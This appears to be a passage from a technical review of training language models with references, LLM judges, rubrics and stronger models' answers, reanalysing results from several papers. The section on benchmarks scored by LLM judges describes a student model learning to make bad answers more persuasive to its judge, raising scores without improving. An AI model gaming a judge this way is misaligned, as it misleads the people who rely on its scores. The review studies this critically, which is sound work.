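The test used 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. In one of them, LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or neater formatting. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters served as judges, and GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, since judges often favour an answer because of its position. The table shows how often, in percent, the judges agreed with people under each of three prompt styles.

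| Style of prompt | Without a reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (earlier work) | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| HREF (earlier work) | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7 | 79.1 (RefEval) |

Adding a reference to either of the older prompts raised accuracy by only about two points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts giving the judge little guidance on how to use the reference. This explanation fits the LLMBar prompt better than the HREF prompt, which already tells the judge to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference. But the HREF prompt also asks which answer the judge prefers on aesthetic grounds, and it never asks for the closest match. RefMatch, a variant of RefEval that mainly asks which answer is more similar to the reference, reached 77.7%, so the instruction to look for a close match probably accounts for most of the gain.

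The paper's headline improvement of 6.8 points is RefEval's gain over the basic LLMBar prompt. Shi and colleagues' own prompt scored 73.7% without a reference, so 1.4 of those points come from better wording and 5.4 from the reference.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.3% with the reference-free prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference (82.4%) than without it (83.3%). GPT-4o, judging with references it had written, improved by less than a point. A reference seems to help mainly when the model that wrote it is stronger than the judge. When Llama-3.1-70B used references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, its accuracy on four of the datasets was 83.4%, against 83.2% with no reference.

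Shi and colleagues also tested whether human editing makes references useful to the strongest judges. They randomly picked 23 of the LLMBar-Adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, and a co-author revised GPT-4o's references for these pairs without seeing the candidate answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%.

This is weak evidence for human references. GPT-4o had already failed on all 23 pairs, so its score on them could not fall, and 1.6 points is about five of the dataset's 319 pairs. Elsewhere, the paper reports that GPT-4o scored 88.9% on the same dataset with its own unedited references, higher than with the edited ones. The co-author was also an expert in language processing, but not necessarily in the subjects of the prompts.

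### Training on the judge's choices

Shi and colleagues first trained the student with SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The student then wrote five answers to each prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself, using DeepSeek's answer as a reference. Each answer's score was its average result across its comparisons. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair for DPO, so 600,000 comparisons produced at most 60,000 pairs.

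The students were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with only basic SFT. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also ran the second stage with other ways of scoring the five answers. ROUGE, like BLEU, counts words and phrases shared with the reference. ArmoRM, a reward model about the same size as the students, uses no reference. The scores are win rates in percent on length-controlled AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH).

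| Training | Llama, AE | Llama, AH | Qwen, AE | Qwen, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no SFT on references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
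| SFT, then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

RefEval beat ROUGE and BERTScore in every comparison, by more than 14 points on AlpacaEval. The judge without a reference also beat both metrics, though its lead over BERTScore was less than a point for Llama on Arena-Hard. So on these benchmarks, a model's own judgement guided training better than matching words against a good answer. RefEval roughly equalled ArmoRM with Llama and did better with Qwen, which is useful for a developer who has references but no preference data to train a reward model.

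The reference contributes less to the judging itself. For Llama on AlpacaEval, SFT on DeepSeek's answers added 28.9 points, self-judging without a reference added another 13.6, and giving the judge the reference added the last 5.6. For Qwen on Arena-Hard, giving the judge the reference added 2.3 points, about the size of the statistical error. Much of the improvement came from copying a far stronger model before the student judged anything, although Shi and colleagues call the procedure self-improvement.

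The benefit also varied across four types of benchmark prompt. The reference helped both students substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less. Many different poems can be good, so an answer's distance from a reference poem is a poor measure of its quality.

They then repeated the training of Llama with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker source model:

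| Source model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SFT only | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reference-free judge | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RefEval | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that RefEval helps whichever model writes the references. It did come out ahead with both sources, but the weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini, helped much more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, giving them to the judge added only 1.8 points, and the student finished 23 points behind one that had copied DeepSeek and then judged itself without references. That result suggests a developer should worry first about which source model to use. On Arena-Hard, giving the judge GPT-4o-mini's references added 16.6 points and brought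 the student almost level with the one that had copied DeepSeek. The paper does not explain the difference, and an obvious explanation is hard to find.

### A strong model as writer or as judge

A developer with access to a strong model can have it write answers for the student to copy, or have it choose between the student's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses. GPT-4 was the usual strong model at the time, and many open models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on answers from the weaker GPT-3.5, then on GPT-4's preferences. The second step brought large gains, which developers attributed to the preferences.

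Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with several pretrained models. For most of them, training on GPT-4's preferences raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, without preferences, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar. The test should have favoured preference training, because the model that supplied the preferences also scored the benchmark, using the same instructions.

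To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a student choosing among 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The student's answers clustered around the 40th percentile and the strong model's around the 80th. Preference training with a penalty for moving away from the starting copy leads to

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(a)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ is the reward learned from the preferences, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the student almost never writes has a tiny $\pi_{\text{start}}(a)$, so even a high reward leaves it unlikely. It also rarely turns up in the preference data, so the reward model learns little about it. SFT has neither problem, since the strong model's answers are the training data.

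Shi and colleagues' first stage fits this account. SFT on DeepSeek's answers beat DPO with ArmoRM from the same starting point in three of four comparisons. Their second stage does not fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that preferences add little after SFT on a strong model's answers, since RefEval added 19 points on AlpacaEval for Llama and 21 for Qwen. One likely reason is that the two studies built their preference pairs differently. Sharma and colleagues paired an answer from the writing model with one from the student, whereas Shi and colleagues sampled five answers from a student already trained on DeepSeek's answers and kept the best and worst. Such a student writes some good answers to reinforce, and Sharma and colleagues expected preferences to help in that case. Newer students may also learn more from preferences. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 7B barely improved even when it trained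 on preferences between answers from Mistral 7B, a better model.

### Judges with correct and faulty references

RefEval's instructions present the reference as reliable, but nobody had checked DeepSeek's 60,000 answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge depends on the reference being correct. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose standard references came from GPT-4. They found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 references and corrected them by hand.

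Six models then answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, with three verdicts per answer. The financial professionals marked the answers to their own questions. Krumdick and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with theirs using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The table covers a task in which the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers. It separates questions the judge could answer correctly itself from those it could not.

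| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When GPT-4o answered a question wrong and used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell to 0.16, about half its agreement with no reference. A correct reference raised it to 0.83. On these questions, the small Qwen model with a human reference was a much better judge than GPT-4o without one, though the two rows cover different questions because each judge failed on different ones.

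Who wrote the reference mattered less than whether it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and the margins of error overlap. The average was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with an irrelevant reference taken from another question, and 0.21 with references slightly altered so that they led to a wrong conclusion. People made those alterations deliberately, so they may differ from a source model's natural mistakes.

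With the altered references, judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. A judge that accepted the reference should have rejected every answer that didn't share its mistake, but the judges passed some of these answers. Usually they had reasoned badly, for example by claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it did not. In some cases, though, a judge identified the reference as wrong, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. BLEU could not overrule a reference that allows five drinks a day on warfarin. RefEval probably would not either, since its instructions state that the reference is correct and the judge replies with only its choice, without written reasoning.

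Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify model-written references. This takes less work than writing them, but verifying 60,000 answers on specialist subjects would still be a large job. They also found that judges accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, especially when they also wrote the reference. This bias matters less for Shi and colleagues' training, where all five candidates come from the student and the reference comes from another model.

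### Turning the reference into a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a strong model reads the prompt and the reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. A judge then checks the student's answer against them, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

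Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes.

One training prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (excess acid in the blood) over the first four hours. The reference calculates a full requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause complications. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation.

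| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No |
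| Avoids omitting the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The safe answer, B, wins by a small margin. If answer A also said that the acidosis was severe and needed careful treatment, it would score 0.51 and overtake answer B, while still recommending more than five times the reference's dose. The rubric improves on BERTScore by including the right dose as an essential criterion, but because the score is a weighted sum, an answer can still make up for a dangerous error by meeting several other criteria.

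Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did best in their main experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on groups of 16 answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical student scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a student whose judge had neither a rubric nor a reference. It scored only slightly higher than a student whose judge had the reference itself. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did poorly because it missed what each prompt required.

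### The HealthBench ablation

A smaller experiment separates the effects of the reference and the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. All the rubric rows below use the single mark from 1 to 10 instead of the weighted formula.

| Training | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
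| Judge with neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with the expert answer as reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without the expert answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the expert answer | 35.9% |

The references here are not a source model's answers. Gunjal and colleagues describe HealthBench's answers as expert-written and add that licensed clinicians had vetted 4,203 of them, which leaves open whether some began as a model's draft. They took the references for their larger medical training set from existing datasets, and describe such answers more loosely as the work of "experts or stronger LLMs". The ablation therefore shows how well a model can turn an expert's answer into a rubric, but not whether a source model's answer would have served as well.

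Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference. That method scored 32.0% against 31.7%, and a 0.3-point gap on 1,000 conversations is too small to support the claim. The model-written rubrics based on expert answers score 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another that appears to use the same set-up, a difference of 1.3 points. The lead of those rubrics over the human-written ones is no more reliable, since at 1.1 points it is also smaller than that difference.

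The gap between 32.0% and 35.9% is better evidence that the expert answer improves the rubric, but the gap depends on which model writes the rubric. In a further test without expert answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, while those from o3-mini, which had written the best rubrics in the table, led to 32.4%. Using GPT-4o's rubrics therefore closed slightly more than half of the gap without any expert answers.

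SFT came last, though the same expert answers were useful to a judge. The other students practised on their own answers and received marks from GPT-4o-mini, which also scored the test. The rubric-trained students also practised against lists of criteria much like the test's. SFT gave its student no information about what would earn marks from that judge or on those lists, so its last place does not show that experts write poor training answers. Expert answers may also leave out points that a physician would consider too minor to mention but that earn marks on a checklist.

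### References pooled from the student's own attempts

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) builds its reference from the student's own answers instead of using an outside one. The student generates eight answers to a prompt. A copy of the student from before training is given all eight, but not the prompt, and combines them into one answer that reconciles their differences. The same copy then derives at least five yes-or-no criteria from the combined answer. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against these criteria, and the share met is the answer's reward for GRPO. For example, if the combined answer on mild high blood pressure yields five criteria, an answer that meets four gets a reward of 0.8.

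The reasoning is that a student's attempts differ where the student is uncertain, and together contain more correct information than any single attempt. Jayalath and colleagues tested three small models on 500 HealthBench conversations, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The standard errors are about 0.01.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
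| Combined answer, no training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| SFT on combined answers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Training with a judge that compares whole answers | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Training with the student's own rubrics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Training with physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The students' own rubrics did about as well as the physicians', better with Gemma and slightly worse with Llama. The combined answer helped, since Llama reached only 0.34 when its starting copy wrote criteria from the prompt alone. The comparison with a judge of whole answers is less informative than it looks, because that judge was told to be as strict as possible in deciding whether an attempt was equivalent to the combined answer. Two good pieces of health advice are seldom equivalent by that standard, so most attempts probably got the same reward, which would have left the student little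 to learn from. A fairer comparison would have used RefEval, in which the judge only picks the better of two answers.

These results suggest that some of the benefit of a source model's references comes from giving the judge something specific to check, which a student can partly supply for itself. A student can't easily supply knowledge it lacks, though on about 1% of the questions in a mathematics test, the combined answer was correct when all eight attempts were wrong. A method that only selects among attempts can't do this. But if all eight attempts gave the wrong alcohol limit for warfarin, the combined answer would almost certainly repeat it, and the rubric might then require it. Progress also stopped once training had made the attempts so alike that there was little left to reconcile. Jayalath and colleagues did not train the same students on a stronger model's references, so it is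 unknown how much a student loses without them.

### Benchmarks scored by LLM judges

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score answers in both training and testing, and Jayalath and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. A student trained this way may learn to produce what the judge scores highly as well as what makes an answer good, and a test scored by the same judge can't separate the two. On HealthBench, the physicians' criteria limit this problem because the judge has to check for particular content, but it still decides whether that content is there.

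Shi and colleagues kept the roles more separate. Their students judged the training answers, while GPT-4 models scored AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. But those benchmark judges compare a student's answer with a GPT-4 answer and have no verified reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o without a reference was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. If a student learned a mistake from DeepSeek that GPT-4o also makes, the benchmark judges would probably reward it.

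*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge by two rates, which makes the problem easy to state. Let $p$ be the true share of a student's answers that are good, $t$ the rate at which the judge passes good answers, and $f$ the rate at which it passes bad ones. The measured score is

$$q = tp + f(1 - p).$$

With $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the student scores 0.55. If training only makes its bad answers more persuasive, raising $f$ to 0.4, the score rises to 0.65 although the student is no better. The error margins in these papers describe how much a score would vary by chance with the same judge, so they do not cover this change. A simple correction that assumes fixed values of $t$ and $f$ would not account for it either.

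Changing the judge can also change scores more than training does. With GPT-4o as the judge in both training and testing, Jayalath and colleagues' method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HealthBench from 0.29 to 0.38. In a side experiment with Llama models as judges, the same kind of student model scored 0.48 or 0.54, depending on which Llama model was the judge during training. These scores are probably higher largely because the test judge was more lenient, so scores from different papers are not comparable even when the benchmark has the same name.

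LLM judges agree with experts more on some tasks than on others. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, studied 20 datasets and advise checking a judge against human verdicts before relying on it. On the long financial tasks of *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between an LLM judge's grades and human experts' from 0.204 to 0.627, but human graders who used the rubric reached a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades for a Polish legal qualifying examination differed substantially from the examining committee's.

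A few results depend much less on how a judge scores answers. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a student on science prompts and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A program read the student's choices, and a model helped only when the program could not. Rubric training beat training with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench. A smaller gain is unsurprising because multiple-choice accuracy covers only part of what the rubrics reward, but the gain suggests that the students learned more than how to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini.

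Jayalath and colleagues measured their gains in mathematics, such as Gemma's rise from 0.70 to 0.78, against exact answers. But these experiments used no rubric, and the students trained on the test problems, without the solutions. For open questions like the one about warfarin, Shi, Gunjal and Jayalath and their colleagues all relied on LLM judges to grade the finished students' answers, so a blind comparison graded by experts is still missing.

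## Experiments that change only who wrote the training answers

A researcher can test whether a source model's answers can replace human ones by keeping the questions, the student and the training procedure fixed and changing only who wrote the answers. Any difference between the trained students then comes from the answers. The experiments described so far rarely allow this comparison. For example, RefAlign's main tests used no human references, and Gunjal and colleagues trained a student on expert answers but did not train a matching student on a source model's answers.

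On mathematics and coding, training on the model's answers usually produces a better student, sometimes by a wide margin. But changing the author changes several things at once, including the answers' length, vocabulary, order of steps and error rate. A developer can therefore use the experiment to choose between sets of answers, but needs further tests to find out why one set trains a better student.

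### Human, GPT-4 and Claude answers to the same questions

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) trained two students, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-2-13B-chat, on five datasets with human-written solutions. These were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems; the algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems; ECQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with a written explanation of the right choice; and HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python programs. Each training run used 1,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH or ECQA, 374 from MBPP, or 82 from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

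GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered the same questions. The table shows each student's percentage of correct answers on test questions from the dataset it had trained on.

| Dataset | Student | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH algebra | Mistral | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
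| MATH algebra | Llama 2 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama 2 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama 2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| MBPP | Mistral | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama 2 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

Models trained on GPT-4's answers outperformed those trained on human answers in all ten rows, and models trained on Claude's answers did so in nine. Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K before training. Training on 1,000 human solutions added about 2 points, while training on 1,000 GPT-4 solutions added about 18. The test had 1,314 problems, so a gap that large is not due to chance.

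Human answers compared most favorably with the other sets when Llama 2 was trained on code. It solved one more HumanEval problem after training on human answers than after training on Claude's, and its MBPP results for all three sets were within two problems of each other out of 500.

Ren and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not trained on. After training on the human explanations in ECQA, Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 25.8%, and Llama 2's fell from 35.0% to 13.2%. GPT-4's explanations raised both scores slightly, to 46.2% and 37.9%. The human explanations averaged 74 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 177. The students probably learned from the human set to answer briefly, which lowers scores on problems that need written working.

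However, training on human answers sometimes led to better scores on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Llama 2 scored 36.0% on GSM8K after training on human algebra solutions, 35.0% after GPT-4's and 31.7% after Claude's. Mistral did better on both algebra and ECQA after training on the human HumanEval programs than on GPT-4's or Claude's.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Ren and colleagues' explanation is that a student learns more from answers written in a familiar style. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for an answer of $N$ tokens is

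$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is the SFT loss divided by the number of tokens and then exponentiated. Suppose the student gives the four tokens of "one to two servings" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.04, so the perplexity is $0.04^{-1/4} \approx 2.2$, about what it would be if the student were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If a terser wording of the same advice has probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 5.6.

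Before fine-tuning, Mistral's average perplexity on the human answers was 4.5 for GSM8K, 5.8 for algebra and 51 for ECQA. On GPT-4's answers, it was 2.4, 2.2 and 6.4. Ren and colleagues suggest that models may have lower perplexity on each other's text partly because their pretraining data overlaps.

Some of the gap on GSM8K may come from the dataset's format. A human solution printed in the paper repeats every calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation meant for an external calculator. If the training set kept that notation, as the example suggests, the human answers were less familiar to the student than ordinary human writing would be.

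### Separating familiarity from added detail

GPT-4's answers are also longer than the human ones, and the extra working might explain why they help. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude write several versions of the answers. The table gives each version's perplexity, average length in tokens and resulting test accuracy in percent for Mistral.

| Training answers | GSM8K: perplexity | Length | Accuracy | Algebra: perplexity | Length | Accuracy |
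|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.5 | 129 | 43.4 | 5.8 | 163 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4's own | 2.4 | 180 | 59.7 | 2.2 | 329 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4's own, step by step | 2.3 | 283 | 57.4 | 2.3 | 452 | 23.9 |
| Human, with detail added by GPT-4 | 2.6 | 315 | 50.6 | 2.6 | 484 | 22.3 |
| Human, in GPT-4's words | 4.8 | 157 | 47.1 | 3.5 | 267 | 31.0 |
| Human, in Claude's words | 2.9 | 160 | 61.4 | 2.8 | 220 | 24.2 |

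Detail alone does not explain the results. When GPT-4 expanded the human algebra solutions to three times their length but kept their wording where it could, accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Students trained on GPT-4's ordinary answers also did better than those trained on its longer step-by-step answers.

Perplexity does not predict how the rows rank by score either. On GSM8K, the expanded human solutions had almost as low a perplexity as GPT-4's own answers, but training on them led to a score 9 points lower. On algebra, the human solutions reworded by GPT-4 had one of the highest perplexities but gave the best result.

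Ren and colleagues also tried to hold the content fixed. They had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then put the lower-perplexity version of each answer in one training set and the higher-perplexity version in another. Training on the lower-perplexity set gave better results in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. With GPT-4's algebra answers, for example, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the lower-perplexity versions and 23.1% after training on the others. But the higher-perplexity set probably consisted mostly of paraphrases, and rewording a solution can make it less clear or introduce mistakes as well as raise its perplexity.

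These paraphrases also show that most of GPT-4's advantage on GSM8K must have a cause other than familiarity, perhaps that its solutions are more complete. GPT-4's less familiar answers had a higher perplexity for Mistral than the human answers did (5.6 versus 4.5), yet Mistral scored 54.7% after training on them and 43.4% after training on the human answers. On algebra, training on the less familiar set led to a score only 2.5 points higher than training on the human answers, so familiarity may matter more there.

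The best evidence for familiarity comes from a test in which the student model, Mistral, rewrote the human answers without help from a stronger model. The prompt included two of Mistral's own correct answers as style examples, and Mistral restated each human solution in that style. A script discarded rewrites with a wrong final answer, which left 73.7% of the GSM8K set. Mistral scored 51.0% after training on these rewrites. This improvement over training on the human answers was about half as large as the one from GPT-4's answers.

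The rewriting worked less well elsewhere. On ECQA it added only 1 point. On algebra only 24% of the rewrites were kept, and training on them gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for training on the human solutions to the same questions. That difference could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 could not follow the rewriting instructions.

Finally, Ren and colleagues let the student answer first and had GPT-4 correct the mistakes with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own. Mistral scored slightly higher on algebra (31.4%) and HumanEval (40.9%) when trained on the corrected answers than when trained on GPT-4's own, and a few points lower on GSM8K and ECQA. A source model can therefore be nearly as useful for correcting the student's answers as for writing new ones.

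### Newer students, and choosing answers by perplexity

In a follow-up, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) repeated the comparison with newer student models and GPT-4o as a source model. The table shows percent accuracy after training on human answers, then after training on GPT-4o's. The figures are averages recalculated from the three separate runs, because most of the averages printed in the paper appear to count the second run twice and omit the third.

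| Student | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.1 / 62.0 | 20.1 / 32.0 | 68.0 / 70.4 | 34.1 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5 / 81.2 | 40.6 / 55.7 | 69.6 / 73.5 | 43.5 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 / 89.6 | 90.0 / 90.4 | 78.0 / 79.3 | 60.4 / 59.8 |

Llama 3 benefited from GPT-4o's answers about as much as Mistral did. With Qwen2.5, the advantage over human answers almost disappeared, and human answers gave slightly better results on GSM8K and MBPP. Qwen2.5 could probably solve most of the mathematics problems before training, so it had little to gain from either set of answers. Who wrote the answers seems to matter most when the model being trained still has a lot of room to improve.

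No single source model or prompt was best for every task. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5 scored 45.7% after training on Claude's answers in one run and 33.9% after training on answers from one of the GPT-4o prompts. The follow-up therefore looked for a way to predict the best set of answers from a small sample, without training a student on each set.

Plain perplexity was a poor guide because repetitive text is easy to predict. When GPT-4o made its ECQA answers as redundant as possible, their perplexity for Mistral was 4.9, compared with 5.6 for its ordinary answers. The follow-up instead uses self-aligned perplexity. The student first answers a different question, and that answer is put into the prompt as an example of style before the perplexity of each candidate answer is measured. Redundant answers then lose their advantage unless the student also writes redundantly.

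The developer scores 50 answers from each source or prompt, then uses the source or prompt with the lowest average score to generate the whole training set. Average accuracy across all tasks and students was 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for always using Claude. The gain is small, but the method requires few resources. On tasks where more training data helped, it did about as well as training a trial student on 100 answers from each source or prompt and choosing the best one.

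### Human authors with more skill

The human answers in these tests do not represent expert work well. Paid annotators wrote most of the solutions in GSM8K and the explanations in ECQA. One human algebra solution finds the distance between two points in a single line and then adds a second method after the word "OR", while GPT-4 names the theorem and works through each step. On ECQA, Ren and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the correct choice, so the model only had to explain that choice.

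Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, used much better human authors. Their volunteers were former competitors in mathematics contests who had become students, professors or engineers. The volunteers wrote out their thinking on 50 problems, averaging about 2,700 tokens per solution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

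After training on the volunteers' solutions to 50 problems, Qwen2.5-32B got 5.5% of its attempts right. It got 19.3% right after training on solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. The volunteers revised their solutions three times, adding labelled stages, simpler special cases, and steps in the order someone might discover them. The scores after these revisions were 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%. Without any training, Qwen2.5-32B had scored 5.4% when given worked examples in its prompt.

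Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since QwQ's solutions averaged about 3,400 tokens and the last human version about 3,200. Correctness does not explain it either, since the student reached 21.2% after training on QwQ solutions with wrong final answers. Removing phrases such as "but wait" from the correct solutions made little difference. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a set of 50 examples. QwQ also comes from the same developer as the student, which probably made its solutions especially familiar to the student.

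Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found that SFT on human solutions can even leave the student worse at new problems than it was before training. They used solutions from an online community of contest solvers to 417 contest problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Mendes and colleagues blame the steps that people leave out. A trained reader can follow a line such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", but a student that imitates it learns to jump to a result it cannot yet derive.

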